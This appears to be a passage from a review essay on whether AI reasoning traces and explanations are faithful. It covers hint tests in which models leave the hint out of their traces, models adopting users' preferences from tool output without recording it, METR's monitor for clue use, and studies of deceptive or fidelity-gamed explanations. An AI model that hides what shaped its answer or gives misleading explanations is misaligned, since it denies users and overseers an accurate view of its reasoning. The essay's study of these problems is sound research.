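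The two scores differed most for the professor hint, at 97.3% and 53.9%. Nearly all of the traces seem to have mentioned the professor, but the stricter judge classified only about half as relying on the professor's opinion. A trace that mentions the professor and then contains a plan to check the answer and arguments for it looks like independent confirmation, even if the model would have argued for a different answer without the hint.

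Using a rough keyword search, Young also found that the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers that followed them. He takes this as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that a short answer leaves out most of what is in the trace. Either way, someone who reads only the answer is much less likely to learn about the hint.

### Hints that the user never typed

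In the metals example, the person asking the question had mentioned the professor themselves, so they might suspect that this influenced the answer. They would have less reason to suspect something in an old email. Many assistants can now search a user's messages, documents and browsing history, and *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a hint comes from these sources.

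They used 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, both much newer than the models in Anthropic's study. In one scenario, a model gets a question about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with evidence of the user's politics. The evidence appears either in the user's message or in a software tool's output, and it is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them.

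Gema and colleagues required the trace to record a decision to tailor the answer to the user's preference, not just mention the preference. All 15 models met this standard less often when the evidence came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. All 15 also met it less often when they had to infer the preference than when a summary stated it.

The researchers combine this rate with how often the answers take the user's side:

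unrecorded adoption = *F* × (1 − *V*)

*F* is the share of answers that follow the user's preference, and *V* is the share of those answers whose traces record the decision to follow it. Unrecorded adoption is *F* × (1 − *V*). If half of a model's answers follow the preference and 60% of their traces record the decision, unrecorded adoption is 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. If only 20% of the traces record it, unrecorded adoption is 40%, even though the model follows the preference just as often.

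Some of these answers may agree with the user by coincidence, since each issue had only two sides. Gema and colleagues limited this problem by counting only cases where the same model had not committed to a position without the evidence. The absolute rates also depended on which model judged the traces, but the same two gaps appeared with both judges.

The models' traces were more open about evidence in the user's message than about evidence from tools. Telling the models to attribute information to its source narrowed this gap for seven of the 15, but for some this was because their traces became less open about evidence in the user's message, not more open about evidence from tools. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close the gap.

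### Is a trace unfaithful if it leaves something out?

Any explanation omits something, so the rest of a trace may be true even if it doesn't mention the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that the hint test confuses incomplete traces with unfaithful ones. A model does many computations in parallel, and a written trace can't report them all.

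They first reproduced the usual result with three small Llama and Gemma models, where the hint test marked at least 80% of the traces as unfaithful. They then ran other tests on the same traces. In one, they replaced the whole trace with three dots and checked whether the answer changed. In another, they trained the model to unlearn a single reasoning step and checked again. For some models, at least half of the traces that had failed the hint test passed the unlearning test, counting only those suitable for it.

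This is good evidence that the text often affected the answer. But it doesn't help the reader in the example with the metals. The remark about the professor may have led the model to write the argument about electrons, and that argument may then have helped it settle on aluminium. Zaman and Srivastava found evidence of this indirect route, since part of a hint's effect passed through traces that never mentioned the hint. A reader of such a trace sees a step that contributed to the answer but still can't tell what would change the answer.

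Their other main argument is weaker. They sampled many traces for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint:

faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of sampled traces that led to the hinted answer, *c* is how many of them mention the hint, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* traces from *n*. With the professor hint, one model's figure rose to nearly 90% at *k* = 16. Zaman and Srivastava read a rising figure as a sign that the traces are incomplete and a flat one as a sign that they are genuinely unfaithful.

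However, the figure rises with *k* whenever some traces mention the hint and others don't. If only 10% of traces mention it, the chance that at least one in 16 does is about 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Someone using a chatbot normally reads only one trace, which would still have a 10% chance of mentioning the hint.

### Tasks that need written steps

The hints in these tests are easy to use. A model can copy an answer from a tag without writing anything about the tag. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). One clue defined the answer as 4,002 plus the length of a Latin phrase. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056, but a model will usually need to write out the counting and addition to find it.

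METR gave three models clues to mathematics problems that they couldn't solve without help, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, which made lucky guesses unlikely. METR also measured how well each model could work out each clue without writing any steps. Among 21,272 reasoning traces where the model needed written steps to use the clue, METR found only three that plausibly neither showed those steps nor mentioned the clue.

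This is a looser standard than acknowledging the clue. METR illustrates it with a clue that gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2. In an invented trace, the model attributes the multiplication to a dream, adds 7 to 16 and answers 23. The trace passes because it includes all the arithmetic, although it is wrong about where the sum came from. A reader could replay the calculation and still not know that the model had been given the answer.

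METR argues that such a trace is still useful for monitoring. It gave OpenAI's o3 the problems and traces, without the clues, and asked it to determine whether each answer came from a clue. o3 identified 99.3% of the answers that did, and correctly cleared 96.2% of those the original model had worked out itself. It nearly always detected the use of a clue, even when the clue was so simple that the original model didn't need to write about it. This may be because an answer to a hard mathematics problem looks suspicious when the trace doesn't derive it.

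These results are encouraging for developers who look for bad behaviour in traces, but less so for ordinary readers. The detector was a language model that METR had carefully instructed, and METR used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues. False alarms would be a problem where clues are rare. If 10 answers in 1,000 came from a clue, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but wrongly flag about 38 others.

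People also ask chatbots many questions that a model can answer without writing out any reasoning. For those questions, METR's results give no reason to expect the trace to include everything that affected the answer. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, also found that some leading models answer better after meaningless filler text, which shows that even a readable trace can leave out some of the model's computation.

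### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

The hint test checks whether the reasoning text leaves out causes of the answer. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) examines whether people understand how the sentences in the text are connected.

They collected 30 traces in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 solved 15 school mathematics problems, all correctly. To find out whether an earlier sentence influenced a later one, they deleted the earlier sentence, kept everything else before the later one, and had the model write the later sentence again. If the meaning changed, they counted the deleted sentence as a cause. In symbols, sentence *c* influences target sentence *t* if

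*M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁) ≉ *M*(*q*, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ without *s*꜀)

where *q* is the problem, *s*₁ … *s*ₜ₋₁ are the sentences before the target, *M* gives the model's next sentence, and ≉ means "does not mean the same as". The model always chose its most likely continuation, so random variation couldn't cause the change. Another model scored how similar the two versions were, and the researchers used only clear cases.

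Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree each answered the same 50 questions. Every question showed part of a trace, with a target sentence and four earlier sentences marked. Participants had to find the only one of the four that was a cause of the target sentence. They could see how the target sentence would begin if the cause were missing.

In the paper's example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to find how many metres he runs in total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." These are the four options:

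| Option | What the sentence does |
|---|---|
| A | Remarks that James is doing sprints |
| B | Restates the problem, including the 60 metres |
| C | Announces that the model will break the problem down step by step |
| D | Proposes to understand the components first |

The correct answer is C, although B looks like the obvious choice because it contains the fact repeated in the target. The 60 metres is still available to the model from the problem when B is removed, but without C the model writes something that begins "So first, maybe I should find" instead.

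Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The best scored 48% and the worst 12%. People who had studied science or who often used AI did no better, and neither did people who took longer over a question. Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but 20.9% on Qwen-3's. The Qwen-3 score is below chance, which suggests that some wrong options attracted people and that they weren't simply guessing.

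Agreement between participants was also a poor guide to the correct option. At least half of them chose the same option on 25 of the 50 questions, and that option was correct on 10 of the 25, or 40%. Guessing would get about six right. The introduction and results give the 40% figure, but the abstract gives 42%, which is impossible for 25 questions because 10 correct choices is 40% and 11 is 44%.

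### What the deletion test measures

Levy and colleagues' experiment shows that people can't predict which deletion from a trace will change the model's next sentence. They conclude that people's understanding of a trace fundamentally differs from the process the model follows. But the experiment is much weaker evidence that people misunderstand how the model reached its answer, because the researchers regenerated only one sentence and didn't compare final answers.

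James runs 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres a week, and someone who reads the trace will expect the model to multiply those numbers. Deleting C changes what the model writes next, but the model may well still do the same multiplication. If so, the reader predicted the solution correctly and was wrong only about what prompted one sentence.

In another question from the paper, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20, and the target sentence multiplies 4 by 20. Most participants chose the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many. The multiplication needs that fact, but the trace repeats it just before the target sentence, so deleting the first mention changes nothing, and the test marked these participants wrong.

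In the other, a model works out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants chose the step that calculated the price of a discounted glass. The correct option was the first sentence of the trace, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the calculation up to that point was the same, but the model went straight on to state the total.

The question about the glasses also supports Levy and colleagues, though. A person who stops to ask "is that right?" usually has a reason for doubt, and a reader who assumes the same of the model will look for the reason in the arithmetic. Here the doubt depended on an opening pleasantry. Some participants in Felder and colleagues' study lost confidence in an answer when they saw the model hesitate. This one example suggests that hesitation can be a poor sign of a mistake, although some hesitations probably do follow real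 ones.

The options also made the task harder than ordinary reading. The sentence immediately before the target could never be an option, because the model would write it again if the researchers deleted it. But the target often follows most obviously from that sentence. The model also always picked its most likely continuation, so a deletion could count as a cause even if it only slightly changed the odds between two possible sentences.

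A more direct test would be to delete a sentence from the model's reasoning, let the model continue to the end, and check whether its final answer changed. The problems would need to be harder, so that some deletions change the answer, and readers would try to identify those deletions. If readers still did little better than chance, Levy and colleagues' conclusion would be much more secure.

### Readable to people or useful to models

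Developers could try to make traces easier to follow, but the traces people prefer may not be the ones that help models most. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) compared four kinds of text for questions about which facts held true at the same time. The first was DeepSeek-R1's original traces. GPT-4o-mini wrote the second and third, which were short summaries of those traces and explanations based on them. A simple program produced the fourth by picking out the relevant facts, which guaranteed correct steps.

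The researchers trained four small Llama and Qwen models on each kind of text, paired with correct answers. They also asked 100 people, 25 for each kind, to rate five examples. The original traces gave three of the four models their highest accuracy, but people rated them lowest, at about 3.4 out of 5 on average, and found them far more mentally demanding. People gave the program's correct steps the highest ratings, mostly above 4.7, but these steps improved the models least. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a companion study, also concludes that correct, readable traces can limit a model's accuracy.

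Bhambri and colleagues recommend using traces to improve models and producing separate explanations for people. Their results only partly support this. They tested which text is best for training another model, not whether DeepSeek-R1 itself would answer worse if it had to reason more readably. The questions were also all of one type, and the program's steps might have been more useful on another task.

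Separate explanations would bring back the problem that Jacovi and Goldberg described, in which an explanation sounds right because someone designed it to. The participants' ratings show how easily this could happen. Bhambri and colleagues measured "faithfulness" by asking whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it matched the facts in the question, but these questions test plausibility rather than faithfulness.

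### What users actually see

Many people who read a chatbot's reasoning are already reading a separate explanation of this kind. DeepSeek-R1 shows its full traces, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries, as Palod and colleagues noted when they designed their study. Bhambri and colleagues add that OpenAI's gpt-oss models produce both a trace and a summary intended for people. Because gpt-oss is open-weight, researchers can examine its full traces.

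The measurements by Young and by Gema and colleagues come from the full traces of open-weight models, so they don't directly describe what users of the best-known chatbots see. When outside researchers run the hint test on a product that shows only summaries, they can't tell whether a hint missing from the summary was also missing from the trace.

A summary can only lower the chance that a reader learns about a hint, unless it adds something that wasn't in the trace. If 70% of traces acknowledge the hint, as in Young's study, and summaries keep four out of five of those acknowledgements, a reader would learn about the hint 56% of the time. The real loss could be smaller or much larger. A summary might easily drop a single remark about a professor in several pages of physics.

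Summaries also make omissions harder to notice. Bhambri and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed that the reasoning had no major gaps or missing steps. People who read DeepSeek-R1's full traces gave an average rating of about 3.3 out of 5. GPT-4o-mini was told to summarize the same traces in under 100 words, and people who read those summaries gave an average of about 4.5.

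## When do explanations give people a false sense of understanding?

An explanation can make people think they understand a system better than they do. They may read too much into a true explanation, feel informed by one that contains no information, or accept one designed to mislead them. A remedy for one of these failures may not fix the others.

### Reading too much into a true explanation

Many explanations cover only one case, and people use them to guess how the system treats other cases. SHAP, a popular method of this kind, takes the difference between a system's prediction and its average prediction and divides it among the facts in the input. Each fact's share, called its *Shapley value*, is the change in the expected prediction when that fact is revealed, averaged over all the possible orders of revealing the facts one at a time.

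Suppose a lender's program predicts an applicant's risk of default based on whether they are self-employed and whether they have an unpaid debt. The table shows two invented rules that the program might follow. All four kinds of applicant are equally common.

| Applicant | Risk under rule A | Risk under rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10% | 30% |
| Self-employed only | 40% | 30% |
| Unpaid debt only | 40% | 30% |
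| Both | 70% | 70% |
| Average | 40% | 40% |

A self-employed applicant with an unpaid debt gets the same explanation under rules A and B. Under rule B, learning first that she is self-employed raises the expected risk from 40% to 50%, because self-employed applicants score either 30% or 70%. Learning it after the debt raises the risk from 50% to 70%. These increases of 10 and 20 points average 15, so self-employment gets 15 points, and so does the debt. Under rule A, each fact adds 15 points in either order.

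That explanation is accurate, but it doesn't tell her what would happen if she paid off the debt. Her risk would fall to 40% under rule A and to 30% under rule B. If she subtracted the debt's 15 points, she would expect 55%, which is wrong under both. Comparing applicants would help, because for someone who is self-employed but has no debt, self-employment still counts for 15 points under rule A but only 5 under rule B, which suggests that its effect under rule B depends on the debt.

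*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people without technical training notice such limits. Participants saw a spreadsheet of 16 loan requests, each with a risk of default that 100 decision trees had predicted from seven facts about the applicant. Red cells marked facts that raised the predicted risk, and blue cells marked facts that lowered it. Participants could load more requests, sort them, or invent an applicant and change the details.

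Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 did the study alone online. They rated their understanding of the system from 1 to 7 at several points. Between ratings, they described in writing how the system worked and took an eight-question test. In six questions, they chose which of five ranges a predicted risk fell into, and in the other two, they chose which of three applicants had the highest or lowest risk.

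| Participants rated their understanding after... | With a moderator | Alone online |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions without explanations | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Describing how the system works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made the online participants feel they understood the system better. But people averaged only 2.85 correct answers with a moderator and 2.66 online, when guessing would give 1.86. After the online participants saw their results, they rated their understanding lower than before seeing any explanations.

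People's answers were closer to the right range than guesses would be, so they had learned something. It's unclear how much they learned from the explanations, because nobody took the test without them. The six people who thought aloud all realised that the facts affected one another, but they often misjudged by how much. One mistake was to remember a rule of thumb, such as "self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk", but miss that another fact about those applicants also mattered.

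Professionals make similar mistakes. According to Chromik and colleagues, the data scientists who misused interpretability tools in Kaur and colleagues' study took the charts at face value and failed to use them effectively to find problems in the data or the model.

Explanations that are easy to understand may be especially likely to give people a false sense of understanding. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues gave 200 people four kinds of explanation, all completely faithful, for simple models that predicted the risk of a disease. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, a bar chart of each measurement's importance doesn't show whether a higher body mass index raises or lowers the predicted risk.

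Of the four kinds of explanation, people best understood the bar charts and the maps of how a prediction changes as two measurements vary. They also over-interpreted these two more than the others, which were the model's structure and a sentence about what would have changed the result. People who over-interpreted an explanation were more confident than those who recognised its limits.

The design may exaggerate this pattern. A person baffled by an equation might answer "cannot infer" to everything, which counts as a failure on the first statement and a success on the second. Hard explanations could therefore seem less misleading partly because people gave up on them. Participants may also have answered some questions from general knowledge, since most people know that a high body mass index is unhealthy. Still, the results on confidence are concerning, because people who feel sure of a mistaken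 reading are unlikely to check it. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits beside it, but they did not test this.

### Does it help to explain or predict first?

Asking people to explain a system in their own words can expose the illusion of explanatory depth, the belief that they understand it better than they do, as Bonezzi and colleagues found with judges and algorithms. In Chromik and colleagues' study, this worked only with a moderator. In the moderated group, 48% of participants lowered their rating of their own understanding after writing their description, and the average rating fell by 0.65 points. In the online group, a quarter lowered their rating, and the average fell by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant.

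Chromik and colleagues think this is because the moderated group made more effort. That group spent 10.9 minutes on the description, compared with 6.7 minutes for the online group. But the groups also differed in other ways, including how they were recruited, so effort may not be the whole reason. If it is, a text box that asks users to explain the system before they continue will probably do little, since most people use software without a moderator watching.

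Making predictions didn't lower people's ratings of their own understanding in either group. After seeing the results, 67% of the online participants and 45% of the moderated ones lowered their ratings. This makes sense, because people can comfortably answer every question using a mistaken idea of the system. A developer who wants users to test their understanding should therefore show them which predictions were wrong.

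A lower rating of one's own understanding isn't necessarily more accurate. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion of explanatory depth. Trying to explain something may therefore make people generally humbler without showing them what they have misunderstood about a particular system. Even someone who understood a loan model well could become less confident. Feedback on predictions is more specific. In Chromik and colleagues' study, the size of the final drop in ratings depended on how many questions people had answered correctly.

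The study also measured how well people felt they understood the model, not whether they trusted or relied on it. Someone who discovers that they don't understand a model might rely on it less, or might decide that they have no choice but to defer to it. To find out, an experiment would have to measure people's lending decisions as well.

### Explanations that contain no information

In a well-known psychology experiment, Langer and colleagues asked people at a library copier to let someone go ahead of them. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the person gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush. Almost as many, 93%, agreed if the person said "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why they should go first.

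*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect in a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used the app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but it recommended salad for lunch.

Ten participants saw no explanations. Ten saw empty explanations, such as the claim that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten learned that the app used her details to work out her calorie needs, and saw how certain each recommendation was. The counts below come from the published answers.

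| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Strongly agreed that they trusted it | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The empty explanations made people feel they understood the app, and increased trust nearly as much as the real ones. Stronger trust was more common with the real explanations, though, so people may not have treated the two as the same. The samples are tiny, and Eiband and colleagues describe the results without testing them statistically. Even the difference between none and four people choosing the salad could be due to chance.

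The empty explanations also had some content. One promised that the mother would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it. All four people who chose the salad in this group said they wanted the best possible result for her, so they may have responded to the promise rather than the meaningless reason that came with it.

According to Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, merely believing that they can get an explanation of an algorithm makes people feel that they understand it. The researchers attribute this to a sense of empowerment. They found that the illusion can lead people to rely on the algorithm's results without good reason, and that its strength depends partly on whether people think an explanation would help them use the algorithm better.

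If this holds in everyday use, a button labelled "Why this result?" could increase reliance among people who never click it. A company could then gain trust by offering explanations, even if they were poor. Researchers who test optional explanations should record who opened them, because higher trust across the whole group might not come from the explanations' content.

As a similar safeguard for experiments, Eiband and colleagues propose comparing a real explanation with an empty one as well as with none. In their study, eight more people trusted the algorithm with real explanations than with no explanation, but only one more than with empty explanations. Adding the empty explanation would help researchers measure what a real one contributes, as Poché and colleagues' empty explanation does for simulated users, but it doesn't protect the app's users. Neither study of empty explanations offers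 a tested remedy for them. Asking people to explain the diet app in their own words might work well, since the empty text would give them almost nothing to write.

Poor explanations don't always reassure people. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports an image-classification experiment in which people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. The difference may be that the diet app's reasons sounded normal, whereas an explanation that points to an irrelevant part of a picture looks like a mistake. If so, an empty explanation reassures people only until they notice something wrong with it.

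### Summaries that hide what a system uses

An explanation can also match a system's outputs almost perfectly while concealing the reason for them. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, showed how someone could do this deliberately. They measure how well an explanation, *E*, matches a system, *B*, by its *fidelity*:

fidelity = 1 − *L*(*E*, *B*)

In the simplest case, *L* is the share of cases in which the explanation and the system give different outputs. Suppose a system labels defendants as risky if they belong to a certain ethnic group. If everyone in that group rents their home and nobody else does, the explanation "renters are risky" has a fidelity of 100%, even though it is wrong about what the system uses. If a defendant in the group bought a house, the explanation would predict that the system no longer labels them as risky, but it still would.

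Real records rarely contain such a perfect match, but several facts together can come close. Lakkaraju and Bastani used the records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States. They first asked 47 law students which facts a program should use to predict whether a defendant would flee or commit another crime. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

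The researchers then built a program that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students considered most relevant. They also summarized it in three short lists of if-then rules, choosing which facts each summary could mention. Forty-one of the students each saw either the program's real rules or one of the summaries, and said whether they would trust the program enough to deploy it.

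| What students saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would trust the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Summary 1 | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Summary 2 | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
| Summary 3 | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are imprecise, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is too large to dismiss. Leaving out race and gender seems to have mattered most, and the students' comments support this. The researchers had warned the students that the summaries showed correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently wasn't enough.

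The students reasoned soundly from what they saw. Most of those who saw the real rules, or a summary that included race and gender, rejected the program. An explanation can therefore help people withhold trust for a good reason, but only if its author doesn't leave that reason out.

Asking people to explain or predict the system wouldn't protect them from a summary like this. Someone who had memorised Summary 3 could describe it fluently and use it to predict about 98% of the program's outputs. Feedback on those predictions would then confirm their mistaken belief. To expose the problem, a test would need pairs of defendants who differ only in race or gender, where the program's outputs differ within each pair but the summary's predictions stay the same.

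Lakkaraju and Bastani tested a partial remedy. They let six other students question the program through an interactive tool, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six said they would trust it, which was much closer to the result for the real rules than to the result for the misleading summary.

That is encouraging, but six people are too few to show how well the tool works. The researchers also didn't test it on a program that ignored race. Such a program could still label one group as risky more often, because other facts in the records differ between groups. Showing its results by race might make people reject it because they wrongly think it uses race. The remedy also requires the system's owner to offer an honest tool that answers the questions users think to ask. A company that wanted to hide something could leave race out of the tool too.

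### Deceptive explanations from language models

Language models make misleading explanations easy to produce, because the same model can generate arguments for either side of almost any claim. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to rate news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). Participants then saw an AI's verdict on each headline and could revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, and others also saw an explanation.

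GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, wrote the explanations by completing the sentence "This is true because..." or "This is false because...". The researchers call an explanation deceptive if it supports the wrong verdict, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. This definition includes a chatbot's mistakes, which look the same to the reader as deliberate deception.

| Deceptive feedback | Effect on belief in false headlines | Effect on belief in true headlines |
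|---|---|---|
| Verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Additional effect of the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The verdicts alone had a larger effect than the explanations added, but the explanations made the verdicts more harmful. Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This comparison wasn't preregistered, and the difference may partly reflect how much room people had to raise or lower their ratings. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can go up by only one point after an honest explanation but down by three after a deceptive one. MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* lists another publication on the subject, whose title contains the weaker claim that deceptive systems with explanations are "just as convincing" as honest ones.

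The logic of an explanation sometimes affected what people believed. They believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was logically invalid. An explanation is *logically valid* if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is. For the false headline that vaccine production is the leading cause of the climate crisis, a valid explanation would be "Vaccine factories emit more greenhouse gas than any other source", although that premise is false. An invalid one would be "Making vaccines uses a lot of energy", which is true but doesn't establish the headline. (Both explanations are invented.)

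This doesn't show that people generally resist bad logic, because invalid explanations made no significant difference for true headlines. If anything, people believed true headlines less with invalid explanations too, which would mean the invalid arguments deceived them more successfully.

The personal traits that one might expect to protect people did not clearly do so:

- People who did well on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not significantly less affected by deceptive feedback.
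- People with more trust in the AI were more influenced by its deceptive verdicts, but trust did not significantly change the additional effect of an explanation.
- People who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a topic believed false headlines more after a deceptive explanation.

Danry and colleagues suggest that overconfidence may account for the last result. But participants rated their knowledge after seeing the AI's feedback, and someone who has just read and believed an explanation about vaccine factories may feel better informed about them. In that case, the deceptive explanation would have created the feeling of knowledge, rather than the feeling making people easier to deceive. Asking about knowledge before showing any headlines would distinguish between these possibilities.

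The experiment didn't test a remedy. Danry and colleagues recommend teaching people to recognise invalid arguments, which would help with the claim about energy use but not with the claim about emissions, because rejecting that one requires checking whether its premise is true. Forcing people to think first, as Buçinca and colleagues did with pictures of meals, might not help much either if people can't check the facts.

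A more promising approach is for the AI to turn its explanations into questions for the reader, as in earlier work that Danry and colleagues describe. In that work, people who got the questions were better at spotting logically flawed statements than people who got no help or people who got ordinary explanations from an AI that was always right. Those questions were meant to help, but Danry and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could use the same technique to become more involved in a person's reasoning, making the deception harder to detect.
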